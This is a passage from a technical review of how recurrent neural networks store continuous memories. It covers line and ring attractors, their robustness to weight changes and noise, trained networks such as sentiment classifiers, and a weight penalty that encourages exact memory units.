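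Changing all four weights at random gives one more outcome. The end state in which only unit 1 is active survives if the change to unit 1's connection onto unit 2 is smaller than the change to its connection onto itself, and the same rule holds for unit 2. If the changes are independent and have the same typical size, each end survives with probability ½. Both survive a quarter of the time, which gives three fixed points (two stable ends and an unstable center). The rest of the time there is one fixed point, either the center or, twice as often, a single end towards which every stored value slides. Ságodi and colleagues obtain the same probabilities for three fixed points and for one. The whole line survives only if the two changes are exactly equal for each unit, which has probability zero.

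Unlike errors in w, errors in the constant inputs can make stored memories drift without changing the eigenvalues. If the inputs are 1.001 and 0.999 and w is exactly 1, the eigenvalues along the segment are still exactly 0 and −2, but the difference x₁ − x₂ rises by 0.002 per time unit wherever it starts. It moves from the center to an end in 500 time units. A zero eigenvalue means that two nearby memories keep their distance from each other, not that either stays in place. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, describes the same failure on a ring, where the stored angle can drift steadily while its long-run rate of forgetting is zero.

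Larger models break in similar ways. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-unit ring attractor that other researchers had proposed as a model of a fly's sense of direction. The ring of fixed points collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, with stable ones alternating with saddles. Their number depended on the direction of the weight change and hardly at all on its size. In every case, a closed ring of slow movement still connected the fixed points.

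### Why weights do not stay exact

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, distinguish noise in the state, which moves the network to another point under the same dynamics, from noise in the weights, which changes the dynamics. Learning is a major source of weight noise because each gradient step depends on the particular batch of examples. A network could therefore reach a line attractor and lose it at the next update. Their example is a tanh network whose weights are all zero. Every velocity is then zero, so every state is a fixed point, but the first gradient step destroys that property.

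One way to protect a line attractor is to leave out the parameters that can destroy it. The original 1997 long short-term memory network (LSTM) gives each unit its own line attractor and, as Park and colleagues point out, has no trainable parameter that can remove it. Later versions added a forget gate, which can. Symmetry can also protect the attractor. Mo proves that if the update rule commutes with a continuous group of rotations, each independent rotation supplies one direction along which memories neither converge nor separate exponentially. Any weights that respect the symmetry preserve these neutral directions. Both designs prevent the network from learning some dynamics it could otherwise have learned. *Emergence of memory manifolds* (Can and Krishnamurthy, 2021) reports a third route, frozen stabilisation, in which a family of networks organizes itself into a state with many memory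 manifolds without symmetry or exact tuning, even when the networks are small.

### The persistent manifold theorem

Ordinary trainable networks have none of these protections. For them, Ságodi and colleagues rely on a theorem that Fenichel proved in 1971. Write the network as dx/dt = F(x) and the imperfect version as dx/dt = F(x) + ε p(x), where p is any change to the velocity and ε is its size. The theorem requires the following of the original set of fixed points and of the change:

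- The set is connected and compact, meaning that it has finite extent and includes its ends. A segment or a ring qualifies, and an infinite line does not.
- Nearby activity returns to the set at a rate that stays above some positive minimum everywhere along it. All eigenvalues away from the set therefore have real parts clearly below zero.
- F and p are smooth, and the change is small both in the velocities and in how steeply they vary from place to place.

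For small enough ε, there is still a set of the same shape that attracts nearby activity, and it lies within a distance proportional to ε of the original. A state on this set stays on it, except that it may leave through the ends of a line. The state moves along the set at a speed proportional to ε.

In the two-unit network, lowering w to 0.99 moves the attracting segment from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ ≈ 1.005. Activity still returns to the segment at a rate of 1.99, while the difference between the units shrinks by 1% per time unit along it. At w = 1.01, the attracting line runs from one stable end through the unstable center to the other. Over the long term, a stored difference decays to zero in the first network and grows until activity reaches one of the ends in the second, but over the first ten time units both networks change a stored difference of 0.4 by only about 0.04.

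On an infinite line, a leak of 1% would produce speeds that grow without limit as the stored value grows, so no single small number would bound the drift. Ságodi and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that energy and other constraints keep neural activity bounded. Because the rectifier has a kink, the smooth theorem does not strictly apply to the two-unit network. The result for networks with a kink requires the line to attract activity from everywhere, which it does here.

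Fast attraction matters because the change also acts in directions off the line. An error of 0.01 hardly affects an eigenvalue of −2, but it could turn one of −0.005 positive, making activity leave the line. The theorem doesn't give a number for how small ε has to be. Mo supplies bounds for discrete-time networks. If a displacement along the line keeps its size at each step and a displacement off the line shrinks to at most a fraction ρ of its size, the gap is 1 − ρ.

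An error that acts directly along the line changes the memory's growth factor by its own size, so an error of 0.01 can make the value decay with a time constant of about 100 steps. Other errors turn part of a displacement along the line into one off the line, or the reverse. If both kinds are present, with sizes b and c, they change the growth factor by about bc/(1 − ρ), where 1 − ρ is the gap. With both at 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, the change is 0.0002, a fiftieth of what a direct error of the same size can produce, and the corresponding time constant is 5,000 steps. Narrowing the gap to 0.05 raises the change to about 0.002. If the errors leak in one direction only, the growth factor does not change. In Mo's numerical tests, the damage rose in proportion to the size of direct errors and to the square of the size of two-way leaks.

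### From a slow line back to a true one

The theorem starts from a perfect attractor and perturbs it, but someone analyzing a trained network finds a slow line and has no perfect attractor to compare it with. Ságodi and colleagues prove a converse for this case. Suppose a connected, compact set attracts activity much faster than activity moves along it, and let η be the drift speed. Then changing the velocity by at most η at any point is enough to turn the set into a true continuous attractor. The construction subtracts the drift at every point of the set and lets the correction fade to zero a short distance away.

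Drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from a continuous attractor in the space of all possible dynamics. The correction can be any velocity field, though, and the proof does not show that training the network's weights could produce it. The proof also bounds only the size of the correction, whereas Fenichel's theorem needs its slope to be small too, so the two results are not exact converses.

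Ságodi and colleagues name four conditions under which we should expect a good memory to have a slow line. The map between activity and stored value must be smooth and nearly one-to-one, the stored value must drift at a bounded speed, and the memory must survive both small noise in the state and small changes in the weights. Fast attraction comes from robustness to weight changes, because a theorem by Mañé shows that a set that survives every small change in the dynamics must attract or repel activity faster than activity moves along it. The network may still move quickly in directions that the output ignores, in which case a small correction gives a continuous attractor combined with irrelevant motion.

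### How much error a given drift speed allows

If the state moves along the line at speed at most η, it can't be further than η t from its starting point after a time t. Averaging over all starting points on the line gives the bound of Ságodi and colleagues:

average error ≤ time × drift speed

Suppose a network stores an angle and its drift speed is 0.001 radians per step. The average error is at most 0.256 radians (about 15 degrees) after 256 steps and at most 2.56 radians (147 degrees) after 2,560 steps. A network that answered at random would be wrong by 90 degrees on average, so once the bound passes 90 degrees, after about 1,570 steps, we can no longer conclude from it that the network remembers anything. After about 3,140 steps the bound exceeds 180 degrees, the largest error possible on a circle, so it holds for any network.

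The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every state always drifts at the maximum speed. In the two-unit network at w = 0.99, the difference drifts fastest at the ends of the line, at about 0.01 per time unit. For starting values spread evenly along the line, the bound after 10 time units is 0.10 and the true average error is 0.05. After 100 time units, the bound is 1.0 and the true average error is 0.32. Always answering zero would give an average error of 0.5, so in this network the bound is useful for about 50 time units, half the time constant of the decay.

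At longer times the outcome depends on where the fixed points are. A slightly damaged ring attractor typically has stable fixed points alternating with saddles, or becomes a limit cycle. If there are 12 evenly spaced fixed points, six of them stable, a stored angle can drift at most 30 degrees before it settles at a stable one. On a limit cycle the error can reach 180 degrees. Two networks with the same drift speed can therefore perform equally well on a short delay but very differently on a long one.

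*Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees* (Ságodi and Park, 2026) studies differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network. It proves that they can imitate a system with a continuous attractor to within any chosen error, for all future time, except on a small fraction of starting states. The network replaces the continuous attractor with a dense grid of stable points, and more points give a finer memory. For example, holding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 would take about 100 stable points, spaced 0.02 apart along the line. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

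### Noise moves the memory even on a perfect line

Noise in the state causes errors even when the weights are exact. The network corrects the part of each random perturbation that points away from the line, but it stores the part that points along the line as if it were input. The variances of independent perturbations add, so the variance of the stored value grows in proportion to time and its typical error grows as the square root of time.

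Suppose each unit in the perfect two-unit network receives noise with standard deviation 0.01 per unit of time. The variance of the difference x₁ − x₂ grows by 0.0002 per time unit, so its typical error is 0.14 after 100 time units and 1.4 after 10,000, which would exceed the range of the line. The sum x₁ + x₂ receives just as much noise, but its typical error never exceeds 0.007 because the network keeps pulling it back.

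Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, derive this diffusion for networks of neurons that fire at random times. The variance after time t is 2Dt, and the diffusion coefficient D is given by

2D = Σ vᵢ² rᵢ

where rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and v is the selection vector from the first section. For a fixed rate per neuron, D falls in proportion to one over the number of neurons, since each spike then moves the shared state less. The coefficient need not be the same everywhere. In a pair of neurons that excite each other, Burak and Fiete show that it rises in proportion to the stored value. With mutual inhibition it is constant.

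Their main result is a lower limit on D. Let J be the rate at which the network's spikes reveal the stored value, in the sense that an ideal observer who reads the spikes for a short time Δt can estimate the value with variance 1/(JΔt). Let τ be the time constant of a single neuron. Then

2D ≥ 1/(τ²J)

Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds, and an observer could read a stored angle to within 1 degree from one second of spikes if the angle did not move. The inequality gives 2D of at least 100 square degrees per second, so the stored angle wanders by 10 degrees or more in that second. Reading the spikes for longer than τ does not help, because the angle has already moved. Burak and Fiete note that noise can also cause a systematic drift, and that small changes to the weights can cancel this drift but not the random wandering.

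Errors from drift and diffusion grow at different rates. With a drift of 0.001 per step and random kicks of 0.01 per step, diffusion causes the larger error until step 100, when both errors reach 0.1. At 256 steps the drift can be as large as 0.26, while the typical random error is 0.16. At 2,560 steps these become 2.6 and 0.5. Making the weights more exact therefore improves long memories much more than short ones. *Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks* reduces a ring network to a single equation for the remembered position, with separate terms for drift and diffusion that a modeller can compare directly.

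When there is noise, an imperfect line attractor can store a value more accurately than a perfect one. In the two-unit network with w = 0.99, both the stored difference and the accumulated noise decay, so the noise variance after 100 time units is 0.009, compared with 0.02 in the perfect network. For a stored difference of 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.013 in the leaky network and 0.020 in the perfect one. For a stored difference of 0.4, the leaky network's error rises to 0.073, mostly because of the lost signal. Vastola and Rajan also found that training linear networks with internal noise favored faster forgetting.

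Isolated stable points also resist noise, because the state returns to its point after a small perturbation. *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between resolution and stability. Widely spaced points store a value coarsely, but closely spaced points hold the state so weakly that noise makes it diffuse from one to the next. The dense grid in Ságodi and Park's theorem solves the problem of drift, but in a noisy network this trade-off limits how dense a useful grid can be.

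*Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* (Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues, 2017) analyzed how accurately people recalled the orientations of up to six colored bars after a delay. In the simplest version of this theory, a fixed pool of neurons is split among K ring attractors, one for each bar, so each ring has fewer neurons and its squared error grows K times as fast. Fitted to the results for six bars, this prediction overestimated people's errors for one and two. A model that first recodes the orientations redundantly across many noisy networks fitted much better. The diffusion limit thus applies to a value stored directly on one line, and a better code can reduce the final error for the same number of neurons.

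### Where the theorem stops applying

The two-unit network shows what happens under larger changes than the persistent manifold theorem covers. At w = 0.5 the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so activity decays along the line a third as fast as it returns to the line. A stored 0.4 falls below 0.003 within ten time units. The line still exists, but it can't hold a memory for delays much longer than the time constant of one unit. Even for small changes, the theorem doesn't guarantee memory over long delays, because a line may persist forever while every value on it drifts to the same point. The theorem describes the consequences of a small perturbation but doesn't predict which perturbation a network will have.

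The results describe networks near a continuous attractor, and Ságodi and colleagues state that the results do not rule out good solutions elsewhere. The feedforward chains of the previous section are one example, because they have no smooth one-to-one map between state and value. Park and colleagues give another, a memory stored in the phase of a limit cycle, which survives small weight changes without tuning. All the networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained had a slow manifold, but they also had linear outputs, which may be unable to read out such a phase, and noise in the state during training. Both choices favor solutions near a continuous attractor, so the slow manifolds in these networks are weaker evidence about networks trained in other ways.

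## What networks learn from a memory task alone

Theory can be used to identify which mechanisms need few resources, are easy to learn or are robust, but not how often ordinary training produces each of them. Some researchers train thousands of networks on one task and sort them by mechanism, which shows which mechanisms occur and how often they occur under the chosen settings. Others analyze a few trained networks in enough detail to explain their answers, which shows how a particular mechanism works. Neither approach explains why training produced that mechanism unless the researchers also vary the training and observe how the result changes.

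Few of these studies train on the final answer alone. Most add a small penalty on the weights or specify the output during the delay, and either can influence the mechanism the network learns.

### Four mechanisms for one task

In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks to add two digits. In each trial, the network receives two noisy signals in turn, each derived from a handwritten 0 or 1 and followed by a delay. It must then output the sum.

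The study's preprint, *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), describes the training in full. Each network has 1,000 tanh units with fixed random recurrent weights. Three outputs feed back into the network, and training adjusts only their readout weights, which in effect adds a rank-three change to the recurrent connections. One output reports the sum. During each delay, the other two must hold constant values that identify the digit just shown. That requirement is an auxiliary objective, so the study is not a pure test of what the task alone produces.

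To identify the mechanism, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped trials at the end of the first delay and let the network run without input for ten times the normal trial length.

- In 703 networks (46%), the activity stayed where it was, at a stable fixed point that represented the digit.
- In 534 (35%), it drifted to a single fixed point that was the same for every stimulus.
- In 182 (12%), it approached a limit cycle.
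- In the other 105 (7%), it ended at a fixed point or on a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus.

None of these is a line attractor. With only two digits to remember, a network does not need a continuous range of resting states. The 534 networks with a shared fixed point held the digit in activity that was still moving toward that point. Many eigenvalues of the Jacobian there had real parts close to zero, so the activity approached slowly. The two memory outputs stayed constant while individual units rose and fell in sequence. Units that peaked at similar times had stronger connections to each other, much as in the feedforward chains of the linear theory.

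These drifting networks tolerated up to a doubling of the delay but gradually lost the digit beyond that, whereas the networks with a fixed point for each digit were unaffected by a delay five times as long. The drifting networks were more robust to noise added to the first signal, and still gave the right answer when the noise had more than ten times the variance of the signal. The networks with separate fixed points failed after modest noise, because it accumulated while the signal was on and pushed the state towards the fixed point for the wrong digit, which the network then held throughout the delay. This noise was in the input, so the result does not contradict the argument that isolated stable points resist noise in the state during a delay.

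The percentages depend on the grid of initial connection strengths, feedback strengths and sparsity levels that Ghazizadeh and Ching chose. Strong feedback weights mostly led to a fixed point for each digit, while weak ones led only to drifting networks and limit cycles. A grid with more strong-feedback settings would therefore have produced more networks with a fixed point for each digit. Sparsity made no significant difference. The drifting solution appeared only when the loss applied to the delays and the response but not to the rest of the trial. With the standard version of the training method, which corrects the outputs throughout the trial, networks trained poorly, and those that did learn were fragile.

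### Delay length, learning rate and limit cycles

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, varied the training conditions much more systematically, in over 35,000 networks. In their main task, a 30-millisecond cue indicates which of two outputs the network must switch on after a delay. The network must keep both outputs off during the delay, then switch on the correct one for 50 milliseconds. No signal marks the end of the delay, so the network has to measure time as well as remember the cue. A network whose state is at rest cannot do this, because the output has to change while the input stays the same.

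Kurtkaya and colleagues describe two solutions. The activity can move slowly through a region of slow points and leave it when the response is due, or it can travel around a limit cycle and reach, at the right time, the part that switches on the output. Both produce the same sequence of active units during a trial. Afterwards, activity that has passed through the slow points settles into a steady state, while activity on a limit cycle repeats the sequence.

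The survey used this difference to sort the networks. It classified a successful network as a limit cycle if its activity still varied after the trial, with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, and as a slow-point network otherwise. This rule is fast enough to apply to thousands of networks, but it doesn't search for fixed points, so the slow-point category includes every successful network that came to rest, regardless of how it kept time before that.

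Short delays produced slow-point networks, longer delays produced limit cycles, and still longer delays made training fail. These boundaries moved to shorter delays as the learning rate rose. A small change to the task, requiring the network to switch its output off after the response, had a larger effect than delay or learning rate. Slow-point solutions disappeared, and nearly all successful networks used limit cycles. This makes sense because a network that leaves the slow region and settles with its output on fails the new version, while activity on a limit cycle keeps moving.

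Two toy models explain the role of the delay. The slow-point model has one variable and one trainable number r:

dx/dt = x² + r

Starting from 0, x reaches infinity after a time π/(2√r), and the output then switches on. A delay T therefore requires r = π²/(4T²). In the limit-cycle model, r is the number of turns per unit of time and the output switches on after half a turn, so the right value is 1/(2T). In both models the loss has a sharp V-shaped minimum, so the gradient does not shrink as r approaches the right value. There is a flat region below that value where the output never switches on within the trial and the gradient is zero. Training fails if one step from the minimum lands in this region.

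When the response lasts as long as the delay, the largest safe learning rate is about 9.1/T⁴ for the slow-point model and 1/(24T²) for the limit cycle, where T is the delay in time constants of a unit. The two rates are equal at T ≈ 15. The slow-point model's rate is nearly nine times the limit cycle's at T = 5, but only about a quarter of it at T = 30.

The full networks partly followed this pattern. The highest learning rate that worked scaled as the delay to the power −2.40, so doubling the delay required a learning rate about five times lower. That exponent is within the −2 to −3 range that the limit-cycle model predicts. When the network also had to switch its output off, the exponent was −1.57, outside the range, even though nearly all of those networks used limit cycles, so the toy models are at best a rough guide to networks with many dimensions.

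The mechanism can also change during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues studied a network whose recurrent weights had rank two, which let them plot the whole flow of its dynamics at different stages. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, training first produced a line of slow points. The line then bent into a curve, and by the end the network had a limit cycle. A researcher who stopped training early would have reported a different mechanism.

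Because the researchers set the delay, the learning rate and the response rule themselves, this survey provides evidence about what causes a network to use one mechanism or the other. However, its task combines a memory for one of two cues with a timer. A task in which the network remembers a continuous value and answers on a signal does not force the state to move, and the same conditions may have different effects there.

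### The same line in different architectures

A task that requires a running total allows fewer alternative solutions. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared plain recurrent networks with three gated designs: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the update-gate network. Gates are learned factors that control how much of its old value a unit keeps at each step. Combining the four designs with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty gave 96 configurations. Each was trained from 30 random starting points, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

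One task was the integration problem from Mante and colleagues, except that the network had to output the running sum of the relevant stream at each of 30 steps. Every architecture formed an approximate line attractor for each context. In the plain networks, a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1 did the integrating. The gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the integration over several of the corresponding directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed this by deleting the directions one at a time, starting with the fastest-decaying, and recomputing how much of a unit input the linear approximation retained. The description of a line attractor as one slow direction with all others contracting strongly therefore only partly fits gated networks.

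The networks also shared a basic structure in each of the other two tasks. Networks trained to remember three on-off signals had eight stable fixed points, like Sussillo and Barak's network. Networks trained to produce a sine wave had one fixed point for each frequency, and their activity oscillated around it. The detailed shape of the activity varied much more between networks. By a common measure of similarity, an untrained network's activity could be closer to that of a trained tanh network than a trained rectifier network's activity was.

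The agreement between architectures is slightly weaker than it looks. The comparison for the on-off task left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total. For the integration task, the arrangement of the fixed points did not depend strongly on architecture, but it did depend on the activation function. All the networks had a weight penalty, which favors a single slow direction in the linear theory, and all had to output the right total at every step. The survey shows that a line attractor does not depend on a particular design of unit. Because all the networks had the same kind of loss, it cannot show whether the task, the supervision at every step or the penalty produced the line attractor.

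### How a network uses a line to judge a review

The same researchers (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) also trained the four architectures on real text, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Each network processes a review word by word, then classifies it as positive or negative. The training data came from 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers analyzed the network that performed best on held-out data. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

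Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the network's state, far fewer than in an untrained network. When the network started from a state it had visited and received no further words, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. This suggested that the state was usually close to a fixed point.

They then searched for those points with the method of Sussillo and Barak, accepting a point if the mean squared change per unit in one step was below 10⁻⁸. A typical unit at such a point changes by less than 0.0001 per word. At that speed, it would drift by less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review of 175 words. The search found about 500 such points, which lay along a curve aligned with the readout weights.

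The eigenvalues at these points show how long the network can remember. Displacements faded with a time constant of about 1,000 words in the slowest direction and about 100 words in the next two. At the end of an average review, about 84% of a signal from the first word therefore remains in the slowest direction, compared with about 17% in each of the next two. In nearly all the other directions, signals fade within a few words.

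Next, the researchers measured what each word does to the state. Let the vector p be the immediate effect of a word near a fixed point. The network remembers only the part of p that the selection vector measures, v · p, and it stores that amount as a displacement along the line. After k more words, the contribution to the state is approximately

λᵏ (v · p) m

where m is the direction of the line and λ is the slowest eigenvalue. Because λ is about 0.999, a word counts almost the same wherever it appears. For positive words such as "great", v · p had one sign, and for negative words such as "horrible" it had the other. For neutral words it was close to zero. This held at fixed points all along the line. The network is in effect counting positive words and subtracting negative ones, and its verdict depends on which end of the line the state is closer to.

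When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point for one word, the error in the next state was only about 10%. Over a whole review the errors accumulated, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear network trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM. Linear integration is therefore nearly enough for the task, but the linear approximation of the LSTM is too inaccurate to replace it.

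Word order can have contributed much to accuracy only on Yelp. There, a classifier that sees which words a review contains, but not their order, scored 93.4%, compared with 95 to 96% for the gated networks. On IMDB the same kind of classifier scored 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks (86.9% to 88.0%). On the Treebank the best recurrent network was only half a percentage point ahead.

The later paper *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* examines phrases such as "not good", where word order matters. One of its tests uses artificial text in which "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens that of the next one. The trained GRU still stored the overall sentiment along a line of slow points with one eigenvalue close to 1. The modifier words also activated faster-decaying directions, which changed how the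 next words counted, so the effect of "not" lasted a few words and then faded.

The exception was the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation and an accuracy of 93.0%, below that of the word-counting classifier. The other eleven combinations of architecture and dataset gave similar results, which is good evidence that gradient descent reliably finds a line attractor on this task. The task itself probably favors a line, because evidence from separate words adds up and a review can end at any length. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the study did not include a comparison task that lacks one of these features.

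### From a line to a triangle

If a line stores the balance between two classes, more classes should need more dimensions. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) tested this with three gated architectures on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and emotion labels.

With three exclusive classes, such as sports, business and world news, the state moved within a flat triangle, with one corner for each class. The triangle contained a matching set of slow points. Two directions of the linearized dynamics kept information for about as long as a document lasts, and almost all the others lost it within a few words. With four classes the slow points formed a tetrahedron, and in general N classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions, called a simplex. The line in the sentiment networks is the case N = 2. Aitken and colleagues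 confirmed the rule for up to ten classes with an invented language that had one evidence word per class and one neutral word.

A network choosing among three classes needs only two numbers, because its choice depends only on the differences in evidence between the classes. If a document contains five words about sports, three about business and two about politics, adding one word of each kind gives six, four and three, and the differences stay the same. When a text can carry several labels at once, the total evidence for each label matters, so the network needs one number per label. Networks that tagged texts with two emotions formed a square of slow points, and the corresponding shape for N independent labels is a hypercube.

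Networks trained to predict star ratings from one to five used a plane rather than a line, even though the ratings lie on a single scale. One dimension roughly recorded whether the words were good or bad, and the other recorded how strong they were. One "horrible" therefore had a different effect from several milder words such as "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. For more than two classes, synthetic data reproduced these dynamics when each word had separate scores for sentiment and intensity, but not when each word had only a sentiment score.

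Aitken and colleagues could predict the dimension of the slow points without training a network. They counted how often each word occurred in each class and used a standard matrix decomposition to find how many independent patterns the table of counts contained. For the main datasets, this number matched the dimension of the slow points in trained networks. Changing the data also changed the attractor's shape in the expected way, which is evidence that the statistics of the data help determine that shape. The strength of the weight penalty mattered too, since strong penalties removed dimensions and weak ones added them.

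Aitken and colleagues expect integration to be only one component of harder language tasks such as translation, which cannot be solved by summing evidence. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which studies networks that classify what a user is asking for, still describes text classifiers in terms of the line and the simplex.

### Two remembered orientations

In text classification, the network adds each new word to the memory it already has. A network that must remember two separate values instead has to keep the second from overwriting the first. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (*Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, 2021) trained networks of 100 units with internal noise to remember the orientations of two lines. The lines appeared one after the other, each followed by a delay of varying length, and the network then reported both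 orientations.

After the first line, the activity for different orientations formed a ring, because a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same as before. Two dimensions accounted for 92% of the variance. After the second line, four dimensions accounted for 93% and three for only 74%. This rules out the most familiar surface for a pair of angles, the surface of a doughnut, which fits in three dimensions. The networks used something close to a Clifford torus, which gives each angle a circle in a plane of its own. With two angles a and b, its points are

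(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

On a doughnut, circles near the hole are shorter than circles on the outer edge, so the precision of one angle would depend on the other. On a Clifford torus, all circles for the same angle have the same length. To distinguish the two shapes, Cueva and colleagues held one orientation fixed and varied the other. The planes for the two orientations were nearly at right angles, and the planes for each orientation stayed nearly parallel when the other orientation changed.

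Both lines entered the network through the same input weights, so a second line at a similar angle would have acted on the same units as the first. When the second line arrived, many units changed their preferred orientation. The memory of the first orientation moved to a pattern of activity that the input weights no longer targeted, and the second took its old position. A stationary ring attractor describes each delay quite well but leaves out this transfer between the delays.

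The main evidence here is the ring shape of the activity, but a limit cycle that stores the angle as a phase could also produce a ring. The varying delays make that unlikely, because the same orientation would be at a different point on the cycle after each delay, and a fixed readout would give the wrong angle.

Cueva and colleagues also showed that an extra output can change what a network remembers. People who see lines at nearly the same angle tend to report them as further apart than they are. Networks trained only to report the two angles had no such bias, with or without noise. Networks that also had to report whether the second line was clockwise from the first showed a similar bias only when trained with noise, which also left their torus slightly distorted.

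### Memory in the size of an oscillation

A network can also store a continuous value while its activity keeps changing. *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Ichikawa and Kaneko, 2021) trained a network of 256 tanh units to compare the frequencies of two noisy sine waves separated by a delay. The loss included only the error in the final decision and a small penalty on the weights, so it did not prescribe the activity during the delay.

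The trained network oscillated throughout the delay, and the size of the oscillation encoded the first frequency, with higher frequencies giving smaller oscillations. This code was absent when the first signal ended and developed during the delay. Signals with the same frequency but different starting phases ended up at different positions on the same loop, so the size of the oscillation did not depend on the phase, which the task did not need. When the second signal arrived, a large oscillation sent the state in one direction and a small one sent it in the other, and the output gave the decision.

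The oscillations all grew slowly towards the same limit cycle, where the memory disappeared. When Ichikawa and Kaneko extended the delay, the state took roughly twelve times as long to reach the cycle as the first signal and the normal delay combined. This time grew longer as accuracy improved during training. The memory is therefore temporary, like the drifting memories in the arithmetic task, but it lasts far longer than the task requires.

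The oscillating input does not fully explain the code, because networks that compared the slopes of two noisy ramps or the amount of noise in two signals also used it. Networks trained on delays about three times as long used it too.

This mechanism resembles an approximate line attractor, even though the activity keeps rotating. The radius of the activity's loop changes slowly, and activity that strays off the surface containing these loops returns to it quickly. The radius therefore behaves like the position on a slow line, and the decision does not depend on the rotation. Ságodi and colleagues' theory allows for this combination.

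## Experiments with penalties on the weights

In the text classifiers and integration networks of the previous section, gradient descent found line attractors that no researcher had specified. Researchers can also add a penalty to the training loss that pushes the weights toward the values a line attractor needs. Schmidt and colleagues do this with manifold attractor regularization (MAR), which they apply to networks without gates. Their main goal was to reconstruct dynamical systems, which means training a network on a recorded time series until it generates the same kind of behavior on its own. They chose a network simple enough that its fixed points and cycles can be calculated exactly, but networks that simple usually fail on long delays because their gradients vanish.

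### A penalty whose minimum is perfect storage

The network updates its state z in discrete steps:

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(0, z(t−1)) + C u(t) + h

The diagonal matrix A sets how much of its own value each unit keeps from one step to the next. W holds the connections between different units, whose signals pass through the rectifier. C weights the external input u, h is a constant input to each unit, and the matrix B maps the state to the output.

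If every diagonal entry of A is 1 and W and h are zero, the update reduces to z(t) = z(t−1) + C u(t). Every state is then a fixed point, and the network adds up its inputs without loss. Other researchers had already initialized the recurrent weights of rectifier networks to the identity matrix, but in those networks the whole state passes through the rectifier, so a unit can hold only nonnegative values. Here the term A z bypasses the rectifier, so a unit can also hold negative values.

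A network made up entirely of such units can do nothing but add. Schmidt and colleagues therefore divide the units into memory units and computing units, and penalize only the memory units:

penalty = μ [ Σ (Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σ Wᵢⱼ² + Σ hᵢ² ]

The sums run over the memory units i, and the middle one also runs over every other unit j. The strength μ could differ between the three terms, but all the experiments use one value. The penalty is zero only when each memory unit keeps its value exactly, receives nothing from other units and has no constant input. It does not apply to the computing units, the connections from memory units to computing units, the input weights C or the readout B.

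The penalty competes with the task loss, so training can settle near perfect storage without reaching it. Small deviations from perfect storage make a memory unit change slowly. With Aᵢᵢ = 0.999, its value decays with a time constant of about 1,000 steps. With Aᵢᵢ = 1 and hᵢ = 0.001, it rises from 0 to 1 in 1,000 steps, which could be used to measure a time interval. Schmidt and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because many natural processes are slow but not permanent.

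### Adding two numbers with two units

The addition problem, a standard test of long memory, shows what a memory unit does and where the penalty interferes with it. At each of T steps the network receives a random number u₁ between 0 and 1 and a marker u₂, which is 1 at two of the steps and 0 at all others. At the last step the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers, and the loss depends only on this output. Both markers come in the first half of the trial, so the network must remember for at least T/2 steps.

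Schmidt and colleagues give an exact solution with one computing unit, which acts as a gate, and one memory unit:

gate(t) = u₁(t) + u₂(t) − 1
memory(t) = memory(t−1) + max(0, gate(t−1))

Without a marker, the gate is at or below zero, so the rectifier outputs zero. With a marker, the gate equals u₁. Suppose the marked numbers are 0.3 and 0.6. At the first marker the gate is 0.3, and one step later the memory rises from 0 to 0.3. An unmarked 0.8 sets the gate to −0.2, so the memory stays at 0.3. At the second marker the gate is 0.6, so the memory rises to 0.9 and stays there until the end.

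This works only if the memory unit's self-connection is almost exactly 1. At 0.99, the unit loses 1% of its value at every step. The stored 0.9 falls to 0.67 after 30 steps (0.9 × 0.99³⁰), and less than 5% of it is left after 300. To keep 95% of the value for 300 steps, the self-connection must be at least about 0.9998.

MAR pulls the self-connection towards 1 and the gate's connection onto the memory unit towards 0, but in the exact solution the gate's connection is 1. If that connection were exactly 0, the memory unit would receive only the raw inputs and could not leave out the unmarked numbers, so the penalty has to be soft. Even a soft penalty distorts the output if nothing else adjusts. If the connection is w and the rest of the exact solution is unchanged, the average squared error is 1.17 (1 − w)², because the squared sum of two random numbers averages 1.17. With μ = 5, the value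 used in the benchmark experiments, the total loss 1.17 (1 − w)² + 5w² is lowest at w ≈ 0.19, and the network would output 0.17 when the correct sum is 0.9.

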